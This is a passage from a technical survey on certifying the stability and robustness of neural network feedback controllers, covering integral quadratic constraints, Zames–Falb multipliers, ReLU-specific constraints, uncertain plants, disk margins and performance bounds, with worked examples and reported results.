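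*Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) still uses the original method for a policy that controls a reaction-diffusion process from its boundary. It assumes a set of states, propagates intervals through the policy and computes local sectors. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) checks invariance more directly. It requires that the next state also satisfy $V \le \rho$ for every disturbance and plant uncertainty considered, and verifies this with LMIs and α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. Its quadratic constraints describe the uncertain parts of the plant and, like the local sectors, may hold only in a bounded region.

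## Constraints over time and constraints specific to ReLU

A sector bound limits a neuron's output at each time step but does not connect one step with the next. It therefore allows a component whose gain jumps from 1 to 0 and back, although a trained neuron applies the same function at every step. Constraints that compare a neuron's signals at different times rule out many of these jumps. ReLU neurons also satisfy inequalities specific to ReLU, which can be used to prove stability in cases where slope bounds cannot.

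### A loop that no sector test can certify

Suppose measurements reach the policy one step late:

$$x(k+1) = 0.8\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad u(k) = -c\tanh(x(k-1)).$$

If the neuron had a constant gain between 0 and 1, the loop would be linear, and it would be stable for every positive $c$ below 1. The frequency response

$$H(\omega) = \frac{c}{e^{i\omega}(e^{i\omega} - 0.8)}$$

has its leftmost point at $-1.125\,c$, so by the circle criterion the sector test proves stability only for $c$ below $8/9$, or about 0.889.

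Part of this gap comes from gains that change over time. Let $c = 0.945$ and let the neuron's gain repeat the pattern 1, 1, 0. Starting from $x(-1) = 1$ and $x(0) = 0.8$, the state cycles through $1,\ 0.8,\ -0.305,\ -1,\ -0.8,\ 0.305$ forever. For larger $c$ the oscillation grows. The gain stays between 0 and 1, so the sector bound allows this behaviour, and no sector test can succeed at $c = 0.945$, whatever Lyapunov function it uses.

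Stability for every constant gain in a sector does not guarantee stability for every fixed nonlinear function in that sector. Aizerman conjectured that it does, but the same cycle gives a counterexample. Take a fixed function $\varphi$ that outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.4 in magnitude, outputs its input unchanged from 0.8 upwards, and rises steadily in between. It lies in the sector $[0,1]$. At the six states of the cycle, it produces exactly the outputs of the switching gain, so the loop oscillates forever, although every constant gain in the sector gives a stable loop.

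Between 0.4 and 0.8 this function has slope 2, whereas the slope of $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. A proof for $\tanh$ should therefore use the slope bound as well. Even with that bound, checking constant gains is not enough, because Kalman's version of the conjecture, which also limits the slopes, is false in general. The proof has to compare the neuron's behavior at different times.

### Integral quadratic constraints

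An *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC) consists of a filter $\Psi$ and a symmetric matrix $M$. The filter is a stable linear system that starts at rest, receives the component's input $v$ and output $w$, and produces a signal $r$. It exists only in the proof. If it has memory, $r(k)$ can combine current values of $v$ and $w$ with earlier ones. The component satisfies the *hard* IQC if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} r(k)^\top M\,r(k) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } T \ge 0,$$

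whatever the input. It satisfies the *soft* IQC if the inequality holds for the infinite sum, provided that $v$ and $w$ have finite energy. A sector bound is a hard IQC whose filter passes $v$ and $w$ on unchanged, since a sum of nonnegative terms is nonnegative over every horizon.

A one-step delay, $w(k) = v(k-1)$, shows the difference between soft and hard IQCs. Over infinite time, the output has the same energy as the input, so the delay satisfies the soft IQC $\sum (w^2 - v^2) \ge 0$. But at step $T$ the delay has not yet output the last input, so the sum up to $T$ equals $-v(T)^2$ and the hard IQC does not hold.

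A Lyapunov proof works on the plant and the filter together. Let $\zeta$ contain the states of both, and let $V(\zeta) = \zeta^\top P\zeta$. An LMI in $P$ and $M$ ensures that

$$V(\zeta(k+1)) - V(\zeta(k)) + r(k)^\top M\,r(k) \le -\varepsilon\,|\zeta(k)|^2.$$

Summing from 0 to $T$ gives

$$V(\zeta(T+1)) + \varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{T}|\zeta(k)|^2 \le V(\zeta(0)) - \sum_{k=0}^{T} r(k)^\top M\,r(k).$$

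With a hard IQC, the last sum is nonnegative for every $T$, so $V$ never exceeds its initial value, the sum of $|\zeta(k)|^2$ is finite, and the state converges. With a soft IQC, the sum may be negative at some finite $T$, and $V$ could then exceed its initial value.

Megretski and Rantzer's theorem accepts soft IQCs because it uses a different argument. It proves input-output stability and does not require $P$ to be positive semidefinite, as *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out. But if $P$ is indefinite, the set $V \le 1$ is no longer an ellipsoid that could serve as a region of attraction.

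With a hard IQC, the earlier induction for local bounds still works, because the summed inequality bounds $V$ at every step. Unlike in the proof with sectors alone, $V$ may rise from one step to the next as long as it stays below its initial value. The filter starts at zero, so the certified starting states are those with $x^\top P_x x \le 1$, where $P_x$ is the plant's block of $P$. A trajectory may temporarily leave this ellipsoid but stays in the box where the neurons' bounds are valid.

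Yin and colleagues use the same theorem for uncertain parts of the plant, which can also satisfy IQCs.

### The off-by-one constraint

For an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 and $\varphi(0) = 0$, let $p = v - w$ be the part of the input that does not appear in the output. As $v$ increases, neither $w$ nor $p$ decreases. If one plots $w$ against $p$, all points therefore lie on one rising curve through the origin. (For ReLU the curve has a vertical piece, which does not affect the argument.)

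Let $F(p)$ be the area under this curve between 0 and $p$, which is never negative. When $p$ moves from $p(k-1)$ to $p(k)$, the area changes by at most

$$w(k)\,\big(p(k) - p(k-1)\big),$$

because $w(k)$ is the curve's height at the end of the move and the curve never falls. Adding up these inequalities, with $p(-1) = 0$, gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} w(k)\,\big(p(k) - p(k-1)\big) \ge F(p(T)) \ge 0.$$

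This is the *off-by-one* IQC, which Yin and colleagues took from work on optimization algorithms. It holds for every $T$, so it is a hard IQC. Its filter stores one number per neuron, the previous value of $p$. If the slopes on the relevant interval are at least $m$, replacing $w(k)$ with $w(k) - m\,v(k)$ gives a sharper constraint.

The switching gain violates this inequality because the sum falls by 0.305 every three steps of the six-step cycle and so has no lower bound. A single curve through the origin cannot produce such a sequence.

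For the delayed loop, a weighted combination of the sector bound and the off-by-one constraint is sufficient. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, they add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} w(k)\,\big(p(k) - 0.4\,p(k-1)\big) \ge 0.$$

In the frequency domain, the circle criterion requires the real part of $1 + H(\omega)$ to be positive. The additional term changes this requirement to

$$\mathrm{Re}\big[(1 - 0.4\,e^{-i\omega})(1 + H(\omega))\big] > 0.$$

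At $c = 1$ the left-hand side equals

$$\frac{(\cos\omega - 0.4)^2\,(2 - 1.6\cos\omega)}{1.64 - 1.6\cos\omega},$$

which is never negative. At $c = 0$ it equals $1 - 0.4\cos\omega$, which is always positive. It depends linearly on $c$, so it is positive for every $c$ from 0 up to but not including 1. The loop is therefore globally stable for all these values. The result is exact, because for $c$ above 1 the loop is unstable even for small signals.

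### Longer memory

The off-by-one constraint is the simplest member of the family of *Zames–Falb multipliers*, the same family that proved stability for every gain in the earlier example of the saturating actuator. The general form compares outputs with values of $p$ up to $N$ steps away:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} w(k)\sum_{i=-N}^{N} m_i\,p(k-i) \ge 0,$$

with $m_i \le 0$ for $i \neq 0$ and $\sum_i m_i \ge 0$. Values of $p$ outside the steps 0 to $T$ count as zero.

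The rearrangement inequality explains why these conditions suffice. Take two lists of numbers and multiply them in pairs. The sum of the products is largest when the largest number meets the largest, the second largest meets the second largest, and so on. Since $w$ and $p$ both rise with $v$, pairing them at the same time step already achieves this maximum. Shifting one list by $i$ steps is another way of pairing them, so it cannot give a larger sum:

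$$\sum_k w(k)\,p(k) \ge \sum_k w(k)\,p(k-i).$$

Adding such inequalities for different $i$ to the sector bound, with nonnegative weights, gives every member of the family.

A multiplier is *causal* if it pairs outputs only with present and earlier values of $p$. An *acausal* multiplier also uses the terms with negative $i$, which pair outputs with later values of $p$. The proof can do this without future values by storing old outputs and pairing them with the present $p$. In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) show that acausal multipliers can be written as hard IQCs in this way, so a Lyapunov proof can use them. Vahedi Noori and colleagues note that the condition that $P$ be positive semidefinite holds automatically if the multiplier has only causal or only anticausal terms (positive or negative $i$) besides $m_0$.

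If the activation function is also odd, as $\tanh$ is, the coefficients $m_i$ with $i \neq 0$ can have either sign, as long as their magnitudes add up to at most $m_0$. ReLU is not odd, and a $\tanh$ neuron loses this symmetry if a bias moves its equilibrium away from zero.

Pauli and colleagues also use a constraint that compares consecutive steps without summing over time. The slope bound requires the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input to lie between 0 and 1. In the switching loop, this ratio reaches 1.44, so the constraint also excludes the oscillation. Pauli and colleagues allow multipliers that combine constraints across neurons and across kinds of constraint more freely than one weight per inequality, but their numerical examples do not use this option.

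### Neurons that share one function

With several neurons, each neuron can have its own coefficients $m_i$. If all neurons apply the same function and the network has no biases, their points $(p, w)$ lie on the same curve. The rearrangement inequality then also applies to pairs from different neurons, and each $m_i$ becomes a full matrix. Every entry of these matrices must be at most zero, except those on the diagonal of $m_0$, and the row and column sums, taken over all the matrices together, must be nonnegative.

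This freedom resolves the earlier example with two neurons whose outputs cancel,

$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + c\,(w_1 - w_2), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = \tanh(x).$$

The separate sector bounds failed for $c \ge 0.5$, although the loop is stable for every $c$. Even without memory, the shared curve gives

$$(w_1 - w_2)(p_1 - p_2) \ge 0.$$

Both neurons receive $x$, so $p_1 - p_2 = -(w_1 - w_2)$. The constraint becomes $-(w_1 - w_2)^2 \ge 0$, which holds only if the outputs are equal. With $V = x^2$, a multiplier above $4c^2/3$, and a small multiple of the sector bounds, the test succeeds for every $c$.

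The corresponding matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere. The same matrix produced the false Lipschitz bound in the coupled version of LipSDP. It is valid here because it multiplies the signals themselves, measured from an origin that both neurons share, rather than *changes* in them.

Biases rule out constraints shared between neurons. Measured from its equilibrium, a neuron with equilibrium input $v_*$ computes $\varphi(v + v_*) - \varphi(v_*)$. This function differs from neuron to neuron, so each neuron needs its own constraint. Pauli and colleagues therefore use the shared constraints only for networks without biases.

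### Results for a car and a pendulum

Yin and colleagues tested the off-by-one constraint on their lane-keeping car, whose policy has two layers of 32 $\tanh$ neurons. They computed the certified ellipsoid for a box of size $d = 0.6$ with and without the constraint. Adding it to the local sectors lowered the trace of $P_x$ from 4.4 to 2.9 and raised the determinant of $P_x^{-1}$ from $3.2 \times 10^5$ to $1.1 \times 10^6$. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large. In four dimensions, that corresponds to axes about 17 percent longer on average.

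The off-by-one constraint had a larger effect on the box, raising the largest $d$ with a solution from 0.67 to 1.4. At $d = 1.4$, the local sector of a first-layer neuron is $[0.63, 1]$, so the proof can cover states for which the neurons are clearly nonlinear.

Pauli and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same car and policy, but also searched for the best $d$. Their Zames–Falb multipliers had a memory of one step and treated each neuron separately.

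| Constraints on the neurons | Smallest trace of $P_x$ | Largest $d$ with a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 3.842 | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and causal multipliers | 2.726 | 1.47 |
| Local sectors and acausal multipliers | 2.696 | 1.51 |

The causal multipliers in the second row amount to the off-by-one constraint. They reduce the trace by 29 percent and raise the solution time from under a second to two minutes. Adding the acausal multipliers reduces the trace by only about one more percent and raises the solution time to 35 minutes, so they are hardly worth including on this loop.

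The second example is a linearized pendulum controlled by a policy with two layers of five $\tanh$ neurons and no biases, which Pauli and colleagues trained to imitate a model predictive controller. One step of memory with separate coefficients for each neuron made almost no difference to the certified region. The region grew considerably only when the multipliers also connected neurons within a layer or across the whole network. The useful kind of constraint therefore depends on the loop, and two examples are too few to predict which kind will help.

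### Inequalities that only ReLU satisfies

Write $q = w - v$ for the negative of $p$. The exact description of a ReLU neuron that Detailleur and colleagues use then reads

$$w \ge 0, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad w\,q = 0.$$

Products of nonnegative numbers are nonnegative, so in a network without biases one can multiply the signals of any two neurons. The resulting constraints have the form

$$q^\top Q_1\,q + w^\top Q_2\,w + 2\,w^\top Q_3\,q \ge 0.$$

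All entries of the symmetric matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and the off-diagonal entries of $Q_3$, must be nonnegative. The diagonal entries of $Q_3$ can have either sign because they multiply $w_iq_i$, which is zero. In the slope-based family, diagonal terms had to compensate for every product between different neurons because the sign of such a product was unknown.

*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) derives constraints of this kind. It also uses the fact that scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. A constraint for neurons that share an activation function therefore stays valid if each neuron's input and output are scaled by the same positive number, even if that number differs between neurons.

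These products can certify the earlier loop with an unstable plant and two ReLU neurons,

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - 0.7\,w_1 + 0.7\,w_2, \qquad w_1 = \max(0, x), \quad w_2 = \max(0, -x).$$

The sector test failed because it also had to cover neurons that always output zero. With $q_1 = w_1 - x$ and $q_2 = w_2 + x$, a short calculation gives

$$q_1q_2 + w_1w_2 - w_1q_1 - w_2q_2 = -(w_1 - w_2 - x)^2.$$

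For ReLU neurons, the first two terms on the left are nonnegative and the last two are zero. The right-hand side cannot be positive, so $w_1 - w_2$ must equal $x$. This rules out the silent neurons whenever $x \ne 0$. Adding the constraint to the change in $V = x^2$ with a multiplier of 1 leaves a quadratic form that cannot be positive, and adding a small multiple of the complementarity terms $w_iq_i$ makes it strictly negative. The loop is therefore globally stable, even though the plant is unstable and the policy has no separate linear path.

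### The complete set of static constraints

Requiring the entries of $Q$ to be nonnegative is stricter than necessary. The quadratic form $z^\top Qz$ only needs to be nonnegative for every vector $z$ without negative entries. A matrix with this property is called *copositive*. For instance, the matrix of the quadratic form $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ is copositive but has two negative entries. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, use this idea to describe every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies.

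They consider one sign pattern of the inputs at a time. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the signs $\pm1$ and $\bar v$ the vector of magnitudes. Then

$$v = D\bar v, \qquad w = \tfrac12(I + D)\,\bar v.$$

For a fixed pattern, $v$ and $w$ are linear in $\bar v$, so any quadratic constraint on them becomes a quadratic form in $\bar v$. The constraint is valid exactly when this form is copositive for every pattern. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ patterns, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 neurons. Testing copositivity is also hard for large matrices, so the paper replaces the copositivity condition with a sufficient condition that an SDP can handle. It also gives the corresponding sets for leaky ReLU and two other piecewise linear activations. A related complete set for *differences* between two inputs gives a tighter Lipschitz bound than LipSDP on a small example.

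Even the complete set cannot identify ReLU uniquely. A quadratic form has the same value at $(v, w)$ and $(-v, -w)$, so every constraint that ReLU satisfies also holds for the flipped function $-\max(0, -v)$. Vahedi Noori and colleagues state that no other function satisfies the whole set. This is slightly too strong. The constraints apply to each pair $(v, w)$ separately, so a function that equals ReLU for some inputs and the flipped ReLU for others also satisfies them.

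A single neuron makes this easy to see. The complete set then consists of all symmetric two-by-two matrices $M$ with

$$M_{11} \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M_{11} + 2M_{12} + M_{22} \ge 0.$$

The identity $w = v$ and the zero map $w = 0$ both satisfy all these constraints. Together, the constraints imply only that the output equals either zero or the input.

Permanently flipping all neurons of a bias-free ReLU network connected to an LTI plant does not affect stability, because it only mirrors every trajectory, but a component that switches between ReLU and its flipped version from step to step can. In the delayed loop, the switching gain with the pattern 1, 1, 0 outputs either zero or its input at every step, so even the complete set allows it. With a quadratic Lyapunov function $V$, the static ReLU constraints cannot certify that loop beyond the sector test's limit of $8/9$. This is because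 $V$ at the next step is a convex function of $w$, so if $V$ decreases for $w = 0$ and for $w = v$, it also decreases for every output in between.

### ReLU constraints across time steps

Since $w$ and $q$ are nonnegative at every step, products of their values from different steps are nonnegative too. The 2025 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues turns such products into hard IQCs for a single ReLU neuron. It proves that these IQCs include all Zames–Falb multipliers for slopes between 0 and 1, and reports stability margins that are sometimes much better than those from Zames–Falb or static constraints.

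The delayed loop with a ReLU neuron shows how large the difference can be:

$$x(k+1) = 0.8\,x(k) - c\,\max(0, x(k-1)).$$

No test that relies only on slopes can certify $c \ge 1$, because it must also cover the linear policy $w = v$, which fails to stabilize the loop from there on. With ReLU, the loop is stable for every positive $c$. The neuron's input is $v(k) = x(k-1)$, so

$$v(k+1) = 0.8\,v(k) - c\,w(k-1).$$

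Multiply this equation by $w(k+1)$. Since $w(k+1)\,v(k+1) = w(k+1)^2$ and $v(k) = w(k) - q(k)$, the result is

$$w(k+1)^2 = 0.8\,w(k+1)\,w(k) - 0.8\,w(k+1)\,q(k) - c\,w(k+1)\,w(k-1).$$

Neither of the last two terms can be positive, so $w(k+1) \le 0.8\,w(k)$ whatever the value of $c$. The neuron's output decays to zero, and the stable plant then settles at zero. The proof uses products of signals up to two steps apart, so an IQC filter with a two-step memory is enough to find it by solving the LMI.

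*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends these constraints to many neurons, so that they can combine the output of one neuron with an earlier signal of another. Its example is a small recurrent network, a network with internal memory, which has the same mathematical form as a closed loop. The network has two ReLU neurons and a linear part in which the effect of past inputs fades slowly. The paper computes upper bounds on the gain from a disturbance to the output of the first neuron.

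The table compares four descriptions of the neurons. The rows marked "grouped" treat several consecutive time steps as one long step, so that static constraints can relate signals within each group. The dynamic rows use an IQC filter. A memory of $N$ steps means groups of $N+1$ steps or a filter that stores $N$ earlier values.

| Constraints on the neurons | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
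| Slope bound, grouped | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Slope bound, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, grouped | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

Without memory, the ReLU constraints reduce the bound from 14.22 to 4.017. One step of filter memory reduces it more, to 1.787, using only the slope bound, so for this network memory helps more than knowledge of the activation function. With slope constraints, the bound stops improving at 1.698, while the ReLU bound is still falling at $N=3$.

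The true gain is at least 1. If the network starts at rest and the first neuron receives a single positive pulse, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and negative feedback then keeps both neurons' outputs at zero. The best bound, 1.136, is therefore at most 14 percent too high. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a longer memory never worsens the optimal bound, since the additional coefficients can be set to zero. They describe the network as an academic example, with only two neurons compared with 64 in the car's policy.

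All these ReLU constraints require an equilibrium at zero and no biases. If a neuron's input is positive at the equilibrium, its output relative to the equilibrium value can be negative, so the condition $w \ge 0$ fails. The sector and slope constraints for individual neurons still hold.

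## Uncertain plants: robust stability, margins and performance

A stability certificate for one plant model proves nothing about a plant that differs slightly from it. The pendulum's rod may be a centimetre longer than in the model, or the motor may deliver 10 percent less torque than the policy commands. Robust control therefore proves stability for a whole set of plants, described by the same kind of inequality that replaces the neurons.

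### Moving the unknown part into a block

Yin and colleagues take this step in their second theorem. They split the plant into a known linear part and a block $\Delta$ that holds everything nonlinear or poorly known:

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B_1q(k) + B_2u(k), \qquad p(k) = Cx(k) + D_1q(k) + D_2u(k), \qquad q = \Delta(p).$$

The signal $p$ enters the block $\Delta$ and $q$ comes out. If the motor's torque is uncertain, for example, $p$ is the commanded torque and $q$ is the error. Setting $q = 0$ gives the nominal plant. The analyst does not know $\Delta$ exactly but assumes that it satisfies a hard IQC with filter output $r$ and matrix $M$.

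The proof treats $\Delta$ like an additional neuron. The LMI adds the term $r^\top M\,r$ to the neurons' sector terms, and the earlier Lyapunov argument for hard IQCs then shows that the state converges. The solver chooses $P$, the neurons' multipliers and $M$ together, with $M$ restricted to a family of valid matrices, and the problem stays convex. One solution proves stability for every $\Delta$ that satisfies the constraint. The certified ellipsoid lies inside the *robust region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop converges for every such $\Delta$.

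### Gain errors, unmodelled dynamics and delays

An actuator with a gain error produces $q(k) = g(k)\,p(k)$, where $g(k)$ is unknown but lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The error therefore satisfies the same inequality as a neuron in the sector $[\alpha, \beta]$.

An actuator may also have dynamics that the model leaves out, so that its error depends on earlier commands. If the error has gain at most $\delta$, then

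$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\big(\delta^2|p(k)|^2 - |q(k)|^2\big) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } T.$$

The inequality holds over every finite horizon because the output of $\Delta$ does not depend on future inputs. Setting the input to zero after step $T$ leaves the output up to $T$ unchanged, and that output has at most $\delta^2$ times the energy of the truncated input. The sector bound for a gain error between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ has the same quadratic form, so one LMI covers both kinds of error. If the error is known to be linear and time-invariant, filters can tighten the constraint.

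The scalar loop shows how the constraints on network and plant combine. Let

$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k) + q(k), \qquad u = -\tanh(x),$$

where the actuator error $q$ is at most 40 percent of the command. With $w = \tanh(x)$, this means $0.16\,w^2 - q^2 \ge 0$. Take $V = x^2$, add the neuron's term $2\lambda w(x-w)$ with $\lambda = 1.45$, and add the actuator's inequality with weight 2.25. The matrix of the resulting quadratic form in $(x, w, q)$ is

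$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & 0.95 & 0.5 \\ 0.95 & -1.54 & -1 \\ 0.5 & -1 & -1.25 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is negative definite, so the loop is globally stable for every such error. With other weights, the test succeeds for any error below 50 percent. That is also the true limit, since an actuator that delivers 1.5 times the command multiplies small states by $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$.

For a delay of $h$ steps, let $q(k) = p(k-h) - p(k)$ be the difference between the delayed signal and the current one. Apart from its sign, $q(k)$ is the sum of the last $h$ changes in $p$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

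$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\big(h^2\,|p(k) - p(k-1)|^2 - |q(k)|^2\big) \ge 0,$$

with $p = 0$ before the start. The filter only has to store the previous value of $p$. The same constraint holds for every shorter delay and for a delay that varies between 0 and $h$ steps.

A linear policy isolates the effect of this constraint. Take the plant $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + u(k-h)$ with $u = -cx$. The small-gain test covers delays of any length, but only for $c < 0.1$. With the constraint above, the proof works for $c < 1.9/(2h+1)$, which is 0.63 for delays of up to one step and 0.38 for up to two. For constant delays of one and two steps, the loop is stable up to $c = 1$ and $c \approx 0.65$, respectively. Some of this gap may arise because the constraint also allows delays that change while the loop runs.

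### The pendulum with its torque limit

The pendulum's equation has two nonlinear terms besides the policy, and Yin and colleagues bound each of them. They write $\sin\theta$ as $\theta - q$, which leaves a linear equation with $q$ as an extra input. For angles within 0.73 rad (about 42 degrees) of zero, the ratio $q/\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.087, which they express as a local sector. The slope of $q$ lies between 0 and 0.2548 over the same range, which they express with an off-by-one IQC.

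The torque limit of 0.7 Nm is also described by a local sector. With the first layer's inputs limited to $\pm0.1$, interval propagation gives the largest torque $\bar u$ the policy can command. If $\bar u$ exceeds 0.7 Nm, the saturation lies in the sector $[0.7/\bar u,\ 1]$, because the motor delivers at least that fraction of the command. The neurons are described only by their local sectors.

The resulting ellipse of angles and angular velocities lies within the assumed limits on the angle and the first layer's inputs, so every trajectory that starts in it converges to the upright position. The same proof covers any other nonlinearity within the bounds on $q$.

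Yin and colleagues plot the ellipse without stating its size, but the assumption on $q$ limits it to angles below 42 degrees. The motor can balance gravity up to about 72 degrees, so some starting positions between the two angles may well be recoverable, but this certificate cannot include them.

### Plants known within intervals

Sometimes an engineer knows only a range for each entry of $A$ and $B$. Zhang and Xu extended the test to such plants in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025). The usual LMI contains $A^\top PA$, which is quadratic in $A$, so they rewrite it as a larger LMI in which $A$ and $B$ appear linearly. If this larger LMI holds with the same $P$ and multipliers at every corner of the box of possible matrices, it holds throughout the box, because every matrix in it is a weighted average of the corners. The same $V$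 then decreases for all these plants, so the argument also works if the entries change from step to step.

The number of corners is the difficulty. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs, there can be as many as $2^{n(n+m)}$. That is 64 for a plant like the pendulum and $2^{96}$ for one with eight states and four inputs. To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu bound the effect of each entry separately. If an entry deviates by $f$ from the middle of its range, with $|f| \le \rho$, it adds a term of the form $2fab$ to the quadratic form, where $a$ and $b$ are linear in the signals. For any $\gamma > 0$,

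$$2fab \le \gamma\rho^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $f$, and the solver chooses the weights $\gamma$. Zhang and Xu derive three versions of the relaxed test and prove that if one has a solution, the others do too. The choice between them therefore affects only computing time.

They compared the corner test and the relaxed test on chains of one to four carts connected by springs and dampers. The spring and damping coefficients could each be off by 5 percent. The policies had two layers of 8 or 16 $\tanh$ neurons and imitated a model predictive controller. The table lists the fastest version of the relaxed test.

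| Carts | Corner test: time | Corner test: volume | Relaxed test: time | Relaxed test: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.531 | 0.098 s | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 288.9 | 0.142 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 2051 | 0.169 s | 2036 |
| 4 | unfinished after 3 hours | – | 0.320 s | 22473 |

For three carts, the relaxed test loses less than one percent of the certified volume and runs about 4,000 times faster.

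Zhang and Xu also certified Yin and colleagues' policy on a linearized pendulum whose length could be off by up to 1 cm in either direction. The certified ellipse had an area of 1.561 with the corner test and 1.560 with the relaxed test. A single length determines all the uncertain entries, but the interval description lets them vary independently, so the proof also has to cover combinations of entries that no pendulum length could produce.

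### Plants known only from recorded data

Suppose that nobody has a model of the plant, but that someone has recorded its states and inputs. In 2026, Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, showed how to insert the recording directly into the LMI. Let the columns of $X$, $U$ and $X^+$ be the recorded states, inputs and next states. If the recording contains $n+m$ steps and is varied enough, every pair $(x, u)$ is a combination of recorded pairs, $x = Xg$ and $u = Ug$. Because the plant is linear, its next state must be $X^+g$, and the change in $V$ is

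$$g^\top\big(X^{+\top}PX^+ - X^\top PX\big)\,g.$$

The test no longer contains the plant's matrices. Without noise, this has little benefit, because the same recording determines $A$ and $B$ exactly and the two tests are equivalent.

The data-based form is more useful when the recording is noisy, because many plants could then have produced it. If the noise has a known energy bound, Zhang and colleagues prove stability for all of those plants with one additional multiplier. They tested the method on the linearized pendulum with three recorded steps. The certified area fell from 1.7601 without noise to 1.4165 with noise, a loss of about 20 percent. The assumed noise was very small. Its total energy over the recording was at most $5\times10^{-7}$ in each state variable, so no single error could exceed about 0.0007. The theorem requires exactly $n+m$ steps, so in this form it cannot use a longer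 recording to average out the noise.

Data from normal operation may also lack variety. If the policy is nearly linear over the recorded states, then $u \approx Kx$, so the inputs add almost no information to the states and one cannot separate the effect of $A$ from that of $B$. An engineer can add a test signal to the input, but Zhang and colleagues do not say when ordinary closed-loop data are sufficient.

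### Gain, phase and disk margins

Aviation authorities often express robustness requirements as margins. The *gain margin* measures how much the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* measures how far sinusoidal signals can shift in phase. A linear loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable when both change slightly at the same time. The *disk margin* allows simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, it requires stability when the command is multiplied, at each frequency, by any complex number

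$$\frac{1 + \delta/2}{1 - \delta/2} \quad\text{with } |\delta| < \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.353$, real values of $\delta$ give factors between 0.70 and 1.43, or about ±3 dB, and imaginary values shift the phase by up to 20 degrees.

A neural policy has no frequency response, so Junnarkar and colleagues restate the margin in terms of signals. If the policy commands $\tilde u$, the plant receives

$$u = \tilde u + q, \qquad p = \tilde u + \tfrac12 q, \qquad q = \Delta(p),$$

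where $\Delta$ is any causal block with gain below $\alpha$. Replacing $\Delta$ with multiplication by a constant $\delta$ gives back the formula above. The margin has thus become a norm-bounded error, and one LMI covers it together with the neurons. To find the largest margin that the test can prove, one repeats it with different values of $\alpha$.

The set contains nonlinear and time-varying errors but no pure time delays, because any delay, however short, shifts the phase by more than 20 degrees at high enough frequencies. With a linear controller, engineers can convert a phase margin into a tolerated delay from the frequencies where the loop's gain is one. This conversion is not available for a neural policy, so a delay needs its own constraint.

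Junnarkar and colleagues simulated a cart that carries a flexible rod and must bring the rod to rest at a target position. Their policy had two internal states and 16 $\tanh$ neurons, and training enforced a disk margin of $\alpha = 0.353$. It reached a reward of about 2250 out of a possible 4000. A linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1500, and two networks without a guarantee reached about 3000. These rewards are averages over three training runs.

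However, the margin is certified for a model with a rigid rod, while the rewards come from a simulation in which the rod bends and the force saturates at 20 N. The paper does not show that the difference between the two models lies within the certified disk. The policy therefore meets the margin as a design target on the rigid model, but this does not guarantee that it stabilizes the flexible cart.

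### From stability to performance

A stable loop may still respond badly to disturbances. *Dissipativity* extends the Lyapunov argument to loops with an external input $e$, such as wind, and an output $z$ that should stay small, such as the tracking error. It requires that

$$V(k+1) - V(k) \le s\big(e(k), z(k)\big).$$

The function $V$ now measures stored energy, and the *supply rate* $s$ limits how much energy can enter in one step. If the loop starts at rest, choosing $s = \gamma^2|e|^2 - |z|^2$ and summing over time gives $\|z\| \le \gamma\|e\|$, so the gain from disturbance to error is at most $\gamma$. Because $\gamma^2$ enters the LMI linearly, an SDP can minimize it while keeping the constraints for the neurons and the uncertain block.

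A global bound on the gain can be misleading if the neurons saturate. Consider

$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) - 0.5\tanh(x(k)) + e(k), \qquad z = x.$$

Large disturbances saturate the neuron, which then does little to reduce the gain, so the gain approaches 2, its value without the policy. If $|e|$ never exceeds 0.88 and the loop starts at rest, the state stays within $|x| \le 1$. In that range, the neuron lies in the sector $[0.76, 1]$, and the gain is at most 1.14. A useful performance guarantee may therefore require a limit on disturbance size as well as on the set of plants.

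Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bound how far the loop strays from a trusted one. Their reference model combines the nominal plant with a classical controller $\pi^*$ and starts in the same state as the real loop. With $\hat x$ for the reference state, the two commands differ by

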